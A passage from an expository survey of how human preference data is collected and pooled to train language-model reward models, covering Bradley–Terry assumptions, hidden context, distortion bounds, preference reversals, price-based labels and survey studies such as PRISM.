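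Few datasets contain repeated comparisons. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point out in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* that people usually compare each answer only once. A dataset with N answers therefore has about N/2 comparisons, but estimating a separate score for each answer takes at least on the order of N log N. Arena has far more comparisons for each item it ranks, because it ranks models rather than individual answers. Sun and colleagues cite 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, or more than 26,000 for each model.

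Reward models make up for the lack of repeated comparisons by treating similar answers alike. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network can recover the true differences in reward this way if people choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes and rewards vary smoothly with the features of the text. Comparisons can therefore contain information about how strong preferences are, but using it requires assuming that choice rates track importance, which Whitfill and Slocum dispute.

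Sun and colleagues also argue that a developer often only needs to rank answers correctly. If an assistant drafts ten answers to Maria's question and shows her the one with the highest score, any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leads to the same answer. The developer doesn't need to know how much better the best draft is than the next.

When training has to trade one prompt against another, the sizes of the score gaps between answers matter as well as their order. A model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so improving its medical answers may make its poems worse. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out examples while training a model with direct preference optimisation, which trains the model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The training loss on 27% of the examples was higher at the end than at the start. Sizes also matter within a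 single prompt if the developer penalises drift from the original model. Doubling every score gap has the same effect as halving the weight λ on that penalty, so the assistant gives high-scoring answers more often.

Labels that record how strong a preference is can solve the problem for one developer. Whitfill and Slocum prove that if each label gives the developer's willingness to pay for the better answer, fitting scores to these amounts will find the most preferred model once the data cover every prompt and answer. They collected a dataset of such price judgments to try the idea. They chose money because five dollars is worth five times as much as one dollar, which isn't true of points on a five-point rating scale. The proof assumes that an extra dollar is always worth the same to the developer, which is reasonable for small sums. It doesn't cover a population in which a dollar is worth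 more to some people than to others.

### When people disagree

Suppose 100 people compare answers A and B. A makes 60 people better off than B does by 1 unit each, and the other 40 worse off by 5 units each. If everyone picks the answer that is better for them, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and its score is higher than B's by the logarithm of 60/40, about 0.4. The gains from A add up to 60 units and the losses to 200, so B is better for the group by 140 units. If the 60 instead gained 5 units each and the 40 lost 1 unit each, the comparison data would be the same, but A would be better for the group by 260 units.

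These totals assume that a unit is worth the same to everyone. Many economists doubt that anyone can compare gains and losses between people this way. If they are right, nobody can say whether A or B is better for the group, only that more people picked A.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a company that trains an assistant for college applicants on its customers' preferences. Most of the customers come from high-income families, and most of them prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of US government aid for low-income students. Training on their choices makes answers slightly more relevant for the majority but hides information that poorer students need to afford college. Income is an example of what the paper calls hidden context, which is information that affects people's choices but isn't given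 to the reward model. The paper proves that when there is hidden context, no method that uses comparisons alone can always rank answers by their average utility to the population.

Randomness in people's choices can also help here, but only partly. The table shows how the share of people picking A changes if each person follows the Bradley–Terry model, with their own gain or loss as the gap.

| Effect of A on 100 people | Share picking A without randomness | Share picking A with randomness | Total effect of A |
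|---|---|---|---|
| 60 gain 1, 40 lose 5 | 60% | 44% | −140 |
| 60 gain 5, 40 lose 1 | 60% | 70% | +260 |
| 70 gain 1, 30 lose 5 | 70% | 51% | −80 |
| 70 gain 1, 30 lose 50 | 70% | 51% | −1,430 |

In the first row, randomness changes the winner from A to B. People with a mild preference for A often pick B by chance, while those who would lose 5 from A almost never pick it. In the last two rows, A still wins, and its share is almost the same whether the minority would lose 5 or 50. When the options are close in value, each extra unit of difference changes the choice probability by about 25 percentage points. But if someone already picks B 99.3% of the time, that probability can rise by less than one point, however much more they would lose from A.

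The last two rows follow an example in *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025). The paper also shows, for a simplified model of answers and users, that standard training weights each person's utilities by the average variance of that person's choices. Variance is highest for someone who picks each of two answers half the time and close to zero for someone who almost always picks the same one. People who care most or are best informed choose most consistently, so they have the least influence relative to the strength of their preferences.

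Aouad and colleagues show that if people's utilities vary symmetrically around the average, the answer that most people pick also has the higher average utility. This condition holds in a family of models that economists commonly use for differences in taste. They propose a training objective that relies only on which answer the majority picks. In simulations with artificial users modelled on real people, where they did not impose symmetry, this objective ranked 8% of pairs differently from the average utility, compared with 12% for standard training.

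The 60/40 example violates the condition. The average effect of A is a loss of 1.4 units, but the effect on the majority is 2.4 units above that average and the effect on the minority is 3.6 units below it. The Pell Grant example also violates it, because a few students have a lot at stake and the rest have very little. Advice about rare but serious problems probably often has this pattern, so the condition is least plausible where a mistake would do the most harm.

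### How other answers affect the ranking

When there are more than two answers, a reward model can score B above A even if most people prefer A to B. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training on pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats another answer in the dataset. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the answers, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

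Suppose 60 people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40 people rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its Borda count (its average win rate) is 0.6. Answer B beats A only 40% of the time but beats C every time, so its count is 0.7. Training therefore scores B above A, although most people prefer A to B. Without C in the dataset, A would have scored higher than B.

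A Borda count records how many answers lie between A and B in each person's ranking, but not how much they matter, so it can't show how strongly the 40 who rank A last prefer the other answers. Suppose the 60 value A at 10, B at 1 and C at 0, and the 40 value B at 2, C at 1 and A at 0. The average value is then 6 for A and 1.4 for B. The majority and the average both favour A, but training still puts B first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist, and that training gives the same order as average utility if people's departures from the average behave like independent random noise with the same distribution for every answer.

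The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the 60 falsely report that they prefer C to B, B's count drops to 0.4 and A comes first. Siththaranjan and colleagues draw the general conclusion about this incentive from the literature on voting, and do not claim to have observed annotators lying.

Reward models that estimate a range of scores for each answer, instead of a single number, can help detect hidden context. Researchers tested such models on a dataset in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained only on the helpfulness data, 77% when it was trained only on the harmlessness data, and 53% when it was trained on both. A developer could use such a drop as a warning that the data mix different standards. The drop would not show whose standard matters more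 or who has the most at stake.

Micha (2025), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, attributes these difficulties to the assumption that people share one true ranking and depart from it by mistake. She proposes that when people have different values, we should judge a method by the standards theorists apply to voting rules. One very weak standard is that a method should rank A above B if everyone prefers A to B. Bradley–Terry training can fail even this standard if the score must be a linear function of the answer's features.

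A related problem arises when annotators choose from longer lists. The Bradley–Terry model and its extension to lists assume the independence of irrelevant alternatives: the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever else is on offer. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a population in which 60% prefer concise answers, 40% prefer verbose ones, and nobody distinguishes between answers of the same kind. If a list contains two concise answers and one verbose answer, each concise answer gets 30% of the choices and the verbose answer gets 40%. A method that assumes independence would therefore score the verbose answer higher than either concise one, even though most people prefer concise answers.

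In simulations by Xu and colleagues, standard training on pairs produced a model that always wrote concise answers, while training on longer lists produced one that always wrote verbose answers. Breaking a full ranking into pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did, should avoid the verbose result, because concise answers still win 60% of the pairs that contain one of each.

### How much welfare a method can lose

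*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how far training on comparisons can fall short of the best result for a population. It assumes that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and chooses between answers according to their own Bradley–Terry model. In that model, the log-odds of choosing one answer over another equal β times the difference in their utilities, so β sets how sharply choices respond to utility. If β is 5, a person who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

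A method's distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means people might get only a third of the average utility they could have had.

If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

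(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This is about 2.5 when β is 5 and about 5 when β is 10. The proof uses a population in which a small minority cares strongly about one special answer. For β = 5, suppose 1% of people value the special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 99% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at about 0.004. The minority almost always picks the special answer, while the majority picks against it only slightly more often than chance. These effects cancel, so each answer in any pair is chosen half the time. The special answer has an average utility of 0.01, two and a half times that of any other, but even unlimited comparison data would not help a developer find it.

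Gölz and colleagues compare standard RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, a method for finding a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in direct comparisons. They consider training with and without a limit on how far the assistant may drift from the original model. For large β, the distortion is as follows.

| Method | No limit on drift | Limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |
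| Standard RLHF | At least about β, at most of order β² | Can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |

The exponential result depends on a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the assistant can produce. Suppose most of the data compare A or B with a third answer, C, which the original model almost never writes. Nearly everyone values A slightly, while a tiny minority loves B. That minority's votes can make B beat C slightly more often than A does, so training favours B. Because the limit on drift from the original model keeps the assistant from switching to C, it writes B, which is worthless to nearly everyone.

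It is an open question whether RLHF can do this badly when people compare answers from the original model, which is closer to the procedure of Ouyang and colleagues. If the developer can choose the pairs in a correlated way, the distortion has no upper limit for a given β. Gölz and colleagues raise this as a concern for Arena, which shows new and highly ranked models more often.

These are worst cases, and they do not show how much utility an ordinary assistant loses. Standard training got 12% of pairs wrong for the simulated users of Aouad and colleagues, which suggests that typical errors may be much milder. A worst-case guarantee also does not ensure a better choice in a particular case. In the example of the 60 and the 40 without randomness, Nash learning would choose A, just as RLHF does.

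Repeated comparisons by the same people would help more than a better way of pooling single ones. Gölz and colleagues note that if a developer could watch one person judge the same pairs many times, the developer could infer that person's utilities up to a constant from the choice rates. With such data for everyone, the distortion would fall to 1. But people would have to make each judgment afresh, and Maria would probably remember what she picked last time. The calculation also requires β to be the same for everyone. Otherwise, a person who reads hastily and picks almost at random looks the same in the data as one who reads carefully but hardly cares which option is chosen.

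## Experiments that compare choices with prices and ratings

A developer who wants to know how much better answer A is for Maria than answer B could ask her not only to pick one, but also to rate each on a scale or name the most she would pay for it. If she has a settled ranking of the two answers, all three methods should put them in the same order. Psychologists tested this assumption on simple bets around 1970 and found that people's rankings changed with the method in a predictable way.

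### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets that paid about the same on average, one fairly safe and the other a long shot.

| Bet | Outcomes | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 99% chance of winning $4, 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of winning $16, 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

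In their first experiment, 173 students said whether they would rather play the safer bet or the long shot in each pair. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. They had chosen the safer bet in 51% of the pairs, but in 83% of those cases they asked a higher price for the long shot. When they had chosen the long shot, they asked a higher price for the safer bet only 6% of the time.

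The students were not indifferent between the bets. They rated how strongly they preferred each chosen bet on a four-point scale, and among those who chose the safer bet, the average rating was 3.10 when they later reversed and 3.06 when they did not. Carelessness doesn't explain the results either. Lichtenstein and Slovic considered a model in which each person has one true preference and sometimes misreports it. The version that fit the data best implied that the two kinds of reversal should be equally common, but 42.5% of all cases were of one kind and 3.1% were of the other.

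Real money reduced the effect but did not remove it. In another experiment, 14 students played their bets on a roulette wheel. A student named a selling price for a bet, and the wheel then produced an offer. If the offer was at least his price, he sold the bet for the offered amount. Otherwise, he played it. Under these rules, a student does best by naming exactly what the bet is worth to him, because any other price can only make him refuse a good offer or accept a bad one. Each student made every decision three times, with reminders of his earlier answers. Eleven of the 14 still reversed at least once.

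The experimenters then tried to get those eleven students to change their answers. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three did so only after hearing how someone could exploit them. Suppose a student says that the long shot is worth $7 and the safer bet $4, but would rather play the safer bet. The experimenter sells him the long shot for $7, swaps it for the safer bet, and buys that back for $4. The student has lost $3 and owns neither bet, and the experimenter can repeat the trades. The last two students refused to change their answers and insisted that they reflected how they felt.

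Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that someone pricing a bet starts from the amount she could win and adjusts it downwards, usually by too little, while someone choosing between bets has no such starting point. Adjusting too little would hardly affect the price of a bet that almost always pays $4, but it would leave the price of the long shot far too high. A second experiment with 49 pairs of bets supported this account. The larger the long shot's prize relative to the safer bet's, the more people priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the size of the prize had almost no relation to which bet they chose.

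Economists were sceptical, and Grether and Plott (1979) designed the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. The reversals persisted, and real incentives seemed to make them more common. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* also found them among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, who presumably had some experience of betting. Other economists proposed that people anticipate regret, which can lead them to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A without making any mistake in pricing.

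Collins and James (2015) describe how Cox and Grether reduced reversals in 1996 by having people value bets in markets with several participants instead of naming prices on their own. This suggests that competition and feedback can bring people's prices closer to their choices. But annotators normally work alone and get neither, so their position is more like that of the original students.

In the earlier example, Maria picked answer A and also priced it higher, at three dollars compared with fifty cents for B. The experiments show that a person can choose one option but put a higher price on the other. One student explained that his view of a bet's worth "changed because it wasn't being compared with something".

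### Rating answers and comparing them

Judgments of AI answers show a similar inconsistency. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) studied answers from Alpaca-7B, an early chat model that is very weak by current standards. Annotators compared 500 pairs of answers, with the option to call a pair equal, and separately rated each answer from 1 to 7. For 59% of the pairs, the result of the direct comparison differed from the result of comparing the two ratings.

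In most of these disagreements, one method found a winner and the other found a tie, which happened in 45% of all pairs. The methods picked opposite winners in only 14% of all pairs, but that is about a third of the pairs in which both picked a winner. The overall agreement of 41% is poor, because two unrelated methods that produced each verdict as often as these did would have agreed on 33% of the pairs by chance.

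The change of format can't explain all of the disagreement, because people also disagreed when they used the same format. A fourth annotator's comparisons matched the majority of three others 63% of the time, with half credit when only one side called a tie. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people attend to different qualities when rating and comparing, but their evidence on which qualities is mixed. They report that people gave denser answers higher ratings and favoured accuracy when comparing. Yet in one of their examples, the annotators who compared the answers preferred the dense one, and those who rated it marked it down for being dense.

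The format also affected which training method looked better. The researchers trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 drafts. Human judges then evaluated the selected drafts against answers from a third model. When the judges compared answers directly, the comparison-trained model's picks raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points over a random draft, and the ratings-trained model's picks raised it by 5.3. When the judges rated answers instead, the gains were nearly equal, at 4.3 and 5.0 points. A developer who uses comparisons for both training and evaluation may therefore overstate the improvement people would notice when reading one answer at a time.

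According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers usually train on comparisons, but some build them out of ratings. For the UltraFeedback dataset, developers paired the highest-rated answer to each prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. "A beat B" in a training set can therefore mean that someone saw both answers and picked A, or that A got a higher rating when the two were judged separately.

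Later work on language models as judges, which developers often use instead of people, suggests one reason why the formats give different results. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave some answers irrelevant features that such judges like. This flipped about 35% of the judges' comparisons, but only 9% of their verdicts when they scored each answer separately. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models gave competing answers average scores that differed by 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, and neither difference was statistically significant. When the same models had to choose, they still picked winners, but often picked a different one when asked again. A forced choice can apparently turn a negligible difference into a win. Neither result shows that people do this to the same degree.

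A more general explanation from psychology is that people often construct a preference when asked for one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies this idea to annotation, especially where a question is ambiguous or concerns values. An annotator whose picks vary may be weighing legitimate considerations differently each time, and a developer can learn from that. But she may also have no view, or be reacting to the wording or order of the answers, and a model trained on her picks would then learn something she doesn't care about.

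*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators did not notice when researchers swapped the preferences they had expressed. Training reward models on the resulting unstable labels had no visible effect on the standard evaluation metrics. The undetected swaps make it harder to treat each pick as a report of a stable preference that the annotator could recognise and defend later. The original picks were not necessarily random, since a person can choose for a good reason and then forget the choice.

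### Beliefs about what a system can do

An annotator's choice may also depend on what she thinks of the system she is helping to train. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The short road is better if the car drives perfectly but worse if it sometimes drifts, so two annotators with the same values can make opposite choices because they disagree about how well the car drives.

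They tested this with videos from a driving simulator. Some participants first watched a car obey the rules and overtake safely, others watched one drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. In each pair, one car drove faster and left less room for error. Participants who had seen the crash were more likely to favour the cautious driving than those who had seen the safe driver (p = 0.015).

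The effect was small. In a random pair with one participant from each of these two groups, the chance that the one who saw the crash responded more cautiously was 31 percentage points higher than the chance of the reverse. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The evidence is also limited because attention checks and balancing reduced the original 259 participants to 46 in each group, and the researchers analysed only the responses in which people said they were extremely confident.

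Dandekar and colleagues also simulated an annotator that judged routes through a grid with a cliff and assumed that the agent moved randomly at a certain rate. In three of the four conditions, training worked best when the assumed rate matched the real one. When the agent moved randomly half the time but the annotator assumed it never did, the agent learned to walk too close to the edge.

The human participants judged driving, so the result may not transfer directly to written answers, but something similar could happen there. Two annotators who want the same thing for Maria could prefer different answers because they disagree about how good the assistant is at arithmetic. One who thinks it is bad at arithmetic may prefer that it send her to a financial adviser, while one who trusts its arithmetic may prefer that it work out her budget.

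### Asking annotators for a price

Whitfill and Slocum proved that comparisons alone cannot always identify the model a developer prefers. They tried to use money to measure the strength of people's preferences, which comparisons leave out. For their dataset, CardinalPrefs, they hired five undergraduates and freelancers to judge more than 25,000 pairs of answers to prompts from Anthropic's training data and Arena. For each pair, the labelers ranked the answers and stated the most they would be happy to spend to get the better one instead of the worse one. This took about 6% to 10% longer than ordinary comparison.

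In one pair of answers to a question about common data structures in programming, one answer explained several and the other consisted only of the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". The labeler valued the difference at 6.34. In another pair, both answers correctly explained the term "nuclear family", but one was more formal and informative, and the difference was worth 0.13. An ordinary comparison would have recorded one win for each pair.

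Labelers earned about $15 an hour and did not pay any of these amounts themselves. Whitfill and Slocum cite research suggesting that hypothetical and real prices are usually similar. However, a labeler pricing a stranger's answer about data structures is not deciding whether to buy it herself, and may instead be judging how important the correction seems. Some labels were not in dollars, because the researchers sometimes set the value of a reference improvement at 1 and asked for other values relative to it. They included both kinds of label to get a larger sample.

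To put the labelers on a common scale, the researchers divided each person's values by that person's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values vary. Suppose one labeler prices three improvements at $1, $2 and $6, and another prices the same three at $10, $20 and $60. After scaling, their numbers are identical. This removes differences that arise because one person is richer or freer with hypothetical money. Scaling one person's values loses no information that matters for training, because multiplying them all by a constant doesn't change how that person ranks models.

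Scaling also removes real differences in how much people care. If the second labeler truly valued each improvement ten times as much, her data would look the same. Another problem arises because the labelers saw different prompts, and no two of them priced the same pair in the training data. A labeler who happened to get many serious medical questions would have widely spread values, and dividing by that spread would shrink them relative to those of a colleague who got grammar questions. Random assignment over thousands of pairs should reduce this problem, but it wouldn't help with users who bring their own questions.

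A model trained on the prices predicted new prices with a mean squared error 55.92% lower than that of a model trained on the comparisons alone. Whitfill and Slocum take this as evidence that the prices contain more information than just which answer won. That is probably right, but the size of the improvement is hard to interpret because only the first model was trained on prices. That training would have helped it match their typical size even if it had learned little about which improvements mattered most. On a small separate set of examples, the labelers' judgments agreed about 67% of the time.

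A more direct test asked labelers which of two models they preferred when the models differed on only three prompts. Training on prices favoured the model they preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on comparisons. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 92% for prices and 33% for comparisons. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that prices help, because the labelers stated their overall preference separately. However, the researchers report that they piloted several designs and expanded the one with promising results, which may have exaggerated the difference.

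The results were more modest when they trained a real language model on CardinalPrefs.

| Test | Trained on comparisons | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured the answer people preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, where the difference was substantive | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, where the difference was stylistic | 66.7% | 55.6% |
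| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training on prices made the model give less weight to style and more to the corrections that labelers priced highly. This is what the method should do, and it matters for cases like Maria's, where an answer's tone may be more attractive than its useful content. But both models did worse than chance on substantive differences, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the paper reports no significance tests for these figures. The two methods performed about equally well on tests of factual knowledge and truthfulness.

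### What a dollar is worth

Converting prices into benefits requires an assumption about money. Whitfill and Slocum assume quasi-linear utility, in which an extra dollar always adds the same amount:

utility = v(answer) + money

The most a person would pay for answer B instead of A is then v(B) − v(A), whatever her income. This causes problems when researchers add up or compare what different people would pay.

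Economists often assume instead that utility rises with the logarithm of wealth, so that a 1% gain matters equally to everyone. Suppose an answer would raise a person's utility by 0.01. If she has wealth w, the most she would pay is the price p at which buying the answer leaves her exactly as well off as before:

ln(w − p) + 0.01 = ln(w)

This gives p = w × (1 − e^(−0.01)), or just under 1% of her wealth. For the same benefit, someone with $20,000 would pay about $199, and someone with $200,000 would pay about $1,990.

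A person who benefits more from an answer may be willing to pay less for it. If the answer raised the poorer person's utility by 0.05 and the richer person's by 0.01, the poorer person would pay about $975, less than half of what the richer person would pay. A company that improved its assistant wherever total willingness to pay was highest would serve the richer person first, although the poorer person would gain five times as much utility.

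Dividing each person's prices by their standard deviation would correct for wealth in the original example, because the richer person's prices are ten times higher for everything. It would not recover the five-to-one difference in benefit, because the two people would look equal even if the poorer one gained five times as much from every answer. To distinguish a person who cares more from one who has more money, a researcher needs to know their incomes and assume how the value of money changes with income.

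### When people pay for what makes them worse off

Even one person's price, given with real money at stake, may be a poor guide to her welfare. The best evidence comes from *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, in which Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) asked Facebook users how much they would have to be paid to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. This amount is their willingness to accept, the least money they would take to give something up. The median was about $100 and the mean about $180. The researchers then paid a random group of the users who would accept less than $102 to deactivate, and compared them with the rest of those users.

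People who deactivated Facebook reported slightly higher well-being, by about 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the distribution to roughly the 54th percentile. This conflicts with the usual reading of the prices people asked to give up Facebook, which implies that losing it should make them worse off before counting the payment. Those who deactivated spent more time with family and friends and more time watching television alone. After the experiment they used Facebook less than the control group, and the price they asked for another period without it was up to 14% lower.

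One explanation is that people overestimated how much they would miss Facebook, partly out of habit. But the trial doesn't show that the whole price was a mistake. The improvement in well-being was small, and people who deactivated knew less about the news, which people may reasonably value even if it makes them less happy. Many participants still wanted a substantial payment to stay away longer. The randomised group also excluded people who asked for $102 or more, so we can infer little from the result about those who valued Facebook most.

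Even without making a mistake, people can pay for something they wish did not exist. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) found that US college students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while everyone else stayed. But they would have paid an average of $28 for all the students, including themselves, to leave together.

These answers are consistent, because a student who quits TikTok by herself misses what her friends are watching and talking about. The $59 partly compensates her for being left out, which happens only because the others still use it. An economist who counted the $59 as a benefit would conclude that TikTok makes her better off, even though she would prefer a world without it. AI assistants might create a similar trap where people compete. A student whose classmates all use an assistant for essays could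 require a lot of money to give it up by himself, and still prefer that nobody had one.

### What users want for giving up a chatbot

In *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025) asked American adults how much they would need to be paid to go without generative AI for a month. The average was $98 per user. They estimated the total benefit to US consumers at $97 billion a year, which implies about 82 million users. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* put the annual benefit at $172 billion by early 2026 and reported that the median value per user had tripled in a year.

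These amounts are far above the $20 monthly price of a standard ChatGPT subscription, and many people pay nothing. They are therefore good evidence that users expect to miss something they care about if they lose access. No number of comparisons between two answers could establish this, because Maria may pick A over B a thousand times and still be willing to give up the assistant for a dollar.

These estimates are weaker evidence about how much better off the users are. As with Facebook, people may misjudge how they would manage without the service, and as with TikTok, some of the value may come from keeping up with others. Testing either possibility would require paying people to stop using chatbots and following what happens to them. The national totals also add up dollars from people with different incomes, so they have the same problem as the example of the two people with $20,000 and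 $200,000. Averages can be misleading too, because a few people who depend on a service for work can raise them considerably.

Like a subscription fee, these valuations cover the whole service, so they reveal nothing about which answers it should give.

### Prices and needs

Whitfill and Slocum suggest giving labelers a fixed budget to spread across improvements, which would partly solve some of these problems. If each labeler had, say, 100 tokens that could not be spent elsewhere, a poor labeler could bid as much as a rich one. Her bids would show which improvements matter most to her, but not whether her top choice matters more to her than another labeler's top choice matters to him, because both would have to spend the same total.

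For needs, it also matters whether researchers ask what a person would pay for a benefit or what she would accept to go without it. The two amounts are almost equal for small benefits. With logarithmic utility, the person with $20,000 would pay $199 for a benefit of 0.01 and accept $201 to give it up. For a benefit of 1, she would pay about $12,600 but demand about $34,400. She can't pay more than she has, however badly she needs something, but there is no limit on what she can ask for. A person with diabetes might offer her last $50 for insulin and refuse any sum to go without it.

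Willingness to accept may therefore reveal a poor person's urgent need when willingness to pay would not. But a high asking price can have other causes. In one of the experiments on bets, students who named selling prices for long shots asked on average $3.56 more than the bets were worth. In another, with different bets, students who named buying prices offered about 4 cents less than they were worth. People also ask a lot for things they are merely used to, as some Facebook users seem to have done.

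Both kinds of price also depend on what the person knows. A researcher could ask Maria for her price again after she has worked out how long her savings will last. The change would show how much of her original fifty cents for answer B was due to not knowing this. Asking again would improve on a single price or pick, but only for facts the researcher thinks to provide.

Even if Maria had full information, the amount she offers would not measure her need. Scanlon's man who would go without decent food to build a monument could know exactly what hunger will do to him and still spend all his money on the monument. To find out whether someone needs something, researchers have to look at what happens when that person goes without it, which in Maria's case means finding out whether she can pay next month's rent.

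## Surveys and interviews about what people want

Preference comparisons cover only the two answers shown. When researchers ask people directly what they want, people can name something no assistant has ever given them, such as frank advice about money, and explain why they want it. A few studies have recorded both what people say they want and what they go on to choose.

### Priorities stated before a conversation

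*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is the largest such record for AI assistants. It covers 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries, recruited in late 2023. Its UK and US samples roughly matched each country's adults by age, gender and ethnicity, but the group as a whole leaned towards White, Western and educated people.

In a survey before talking to any model, each participant used sliders to rate their agreement with statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses". They then held about six short conversations, some on any topic they liked, some on their values and some on a controversial issue. Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Participants had no instructions about what makes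 an answer good, unlike the contractors who worked for Ouyang and colleagues. After each conversation, they rated how well their favourite answer had done on the qualities from the survey and how much each quality had mattered in choosing it.

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) calculated these average scores, out of 100, from nearly all of the data.

| Quality | Importance stated beforehand | Importance in choosing an answer |
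|---|---|---|
| Helpful and relevant | 90 | 83 |
| Factual and informative | 89 | 79 |
| Well written | 87 | 83 |
| Safe | 81 | 72 |
| Covers several viewpoints | 76 | 66 |
| Creative | 70 | 62 |
| Reflects my values | 54 | 67 |

Participants' stated priorities match the reasons they later gave for choosing answers fairly well on average, but Kirk and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the two at the individual level. They suggest several explanations. A participant may not know what she cares about until she sees actual answers, or she may exaggerate her concern for safety because researchers are asking. Or she may sincerely care about safety but find none of the answers safe, or ask only about topics like recipes and travel, where safety hardly comes up. In the last two cases, her stated priority would be accurate and the mismatch would come from the conversations.

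Chen and colleagues examined which features of an answer were linked to higher ratings. They compared answers to the same prompt, controlling for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen. Length, which the survey had never asked about, had the strongest link to ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.6 points higher out of 100, although the models had instructions to stay under 50 words. Refusals and disclaimers lowered the rating by 2.1 points per standard deviation.

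The researchers then tested whether people who gave a quality high priority also rewarded it more, and the result depended on how they measured the quality. When they used features of the text, such as the number of figures and capitalised words as a sign of factual content, stated priorities made almost no difference. When they used other participants' opinions of each model instead, people who prioritised factual answers gave higher ratings to models that others considered factual. The average effect across the seven qualities was 0.93 points, compared with 0.08 for the text features. The 0.93-point effect vanished when the researchers deliberately paired each priority with the wrong quality.

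The text features were poor measures. For instance, the count of numerals and capitals had almost no relation to whether participants thought an answer was factual. Some of the apparent gap between what people say and what they choose therefore comes from how researchers measured it. Participants' opinions of the models are also imperfect measures, because those who thought well of a model on one quality tended to think well of it on all of them.

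Specific requests were more informative than general priorities, at least about length. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in their written comments favored longer answers less in their other conversations, including later ones. The researchers found no detectable link between this preference and how participants rated the seven qualities relative to one another on the sliders. So if Maria writes "ask about my savings before you advise me", a developer may learn more about which answers she will prefer than from her saying that honesty is very important. Chen and colleagues had too little data to show the same for other kinds of requests, and their rules for finding requests missed most of the indirect ones.

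Even so, what individuals said did little to predict their choices. A model trained on everyone's ratings put pairs of answers in the right order 65.8% of the time. Adding a person's stated priorities did not detectably improve its accuracy. The most useful kinds of personal information added only 0.13 percentage points, while a better statistical model with no personal information added 1.11. People did differ in lasting ways, particularly over length, but a median of six conversations each was too little data to work out who preferred what. *Drift* (2025) reports a similarly weak result for GPT-4-turbo, which correctly predicted individual PRISM participants' preferences about 57% of the time from their descriptions of themselves and what they wanted.

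### What people write when they choose the words

The sliders measured only qualities that the researchers had thought of. PRISM also asked participants to imagine instructing an AI model and to describe in two to five sentences how it should behave. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) sorted the 1,500 replies by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common, appearing in 49% of the replies, and most other values appeared in fewer than a quarter.

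People who asked for truthfulness wanted different things. Some wanted sources for every claim, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted views that they thought others were suppressing or avoiding. They also disagreed about whether an assistant should seem human and how strictly it should refuse requests. Someone who trusts official experts and someone who distrusts them could both set a "factual" slider to 90, even though an answer that satisfied one might annoy the other.

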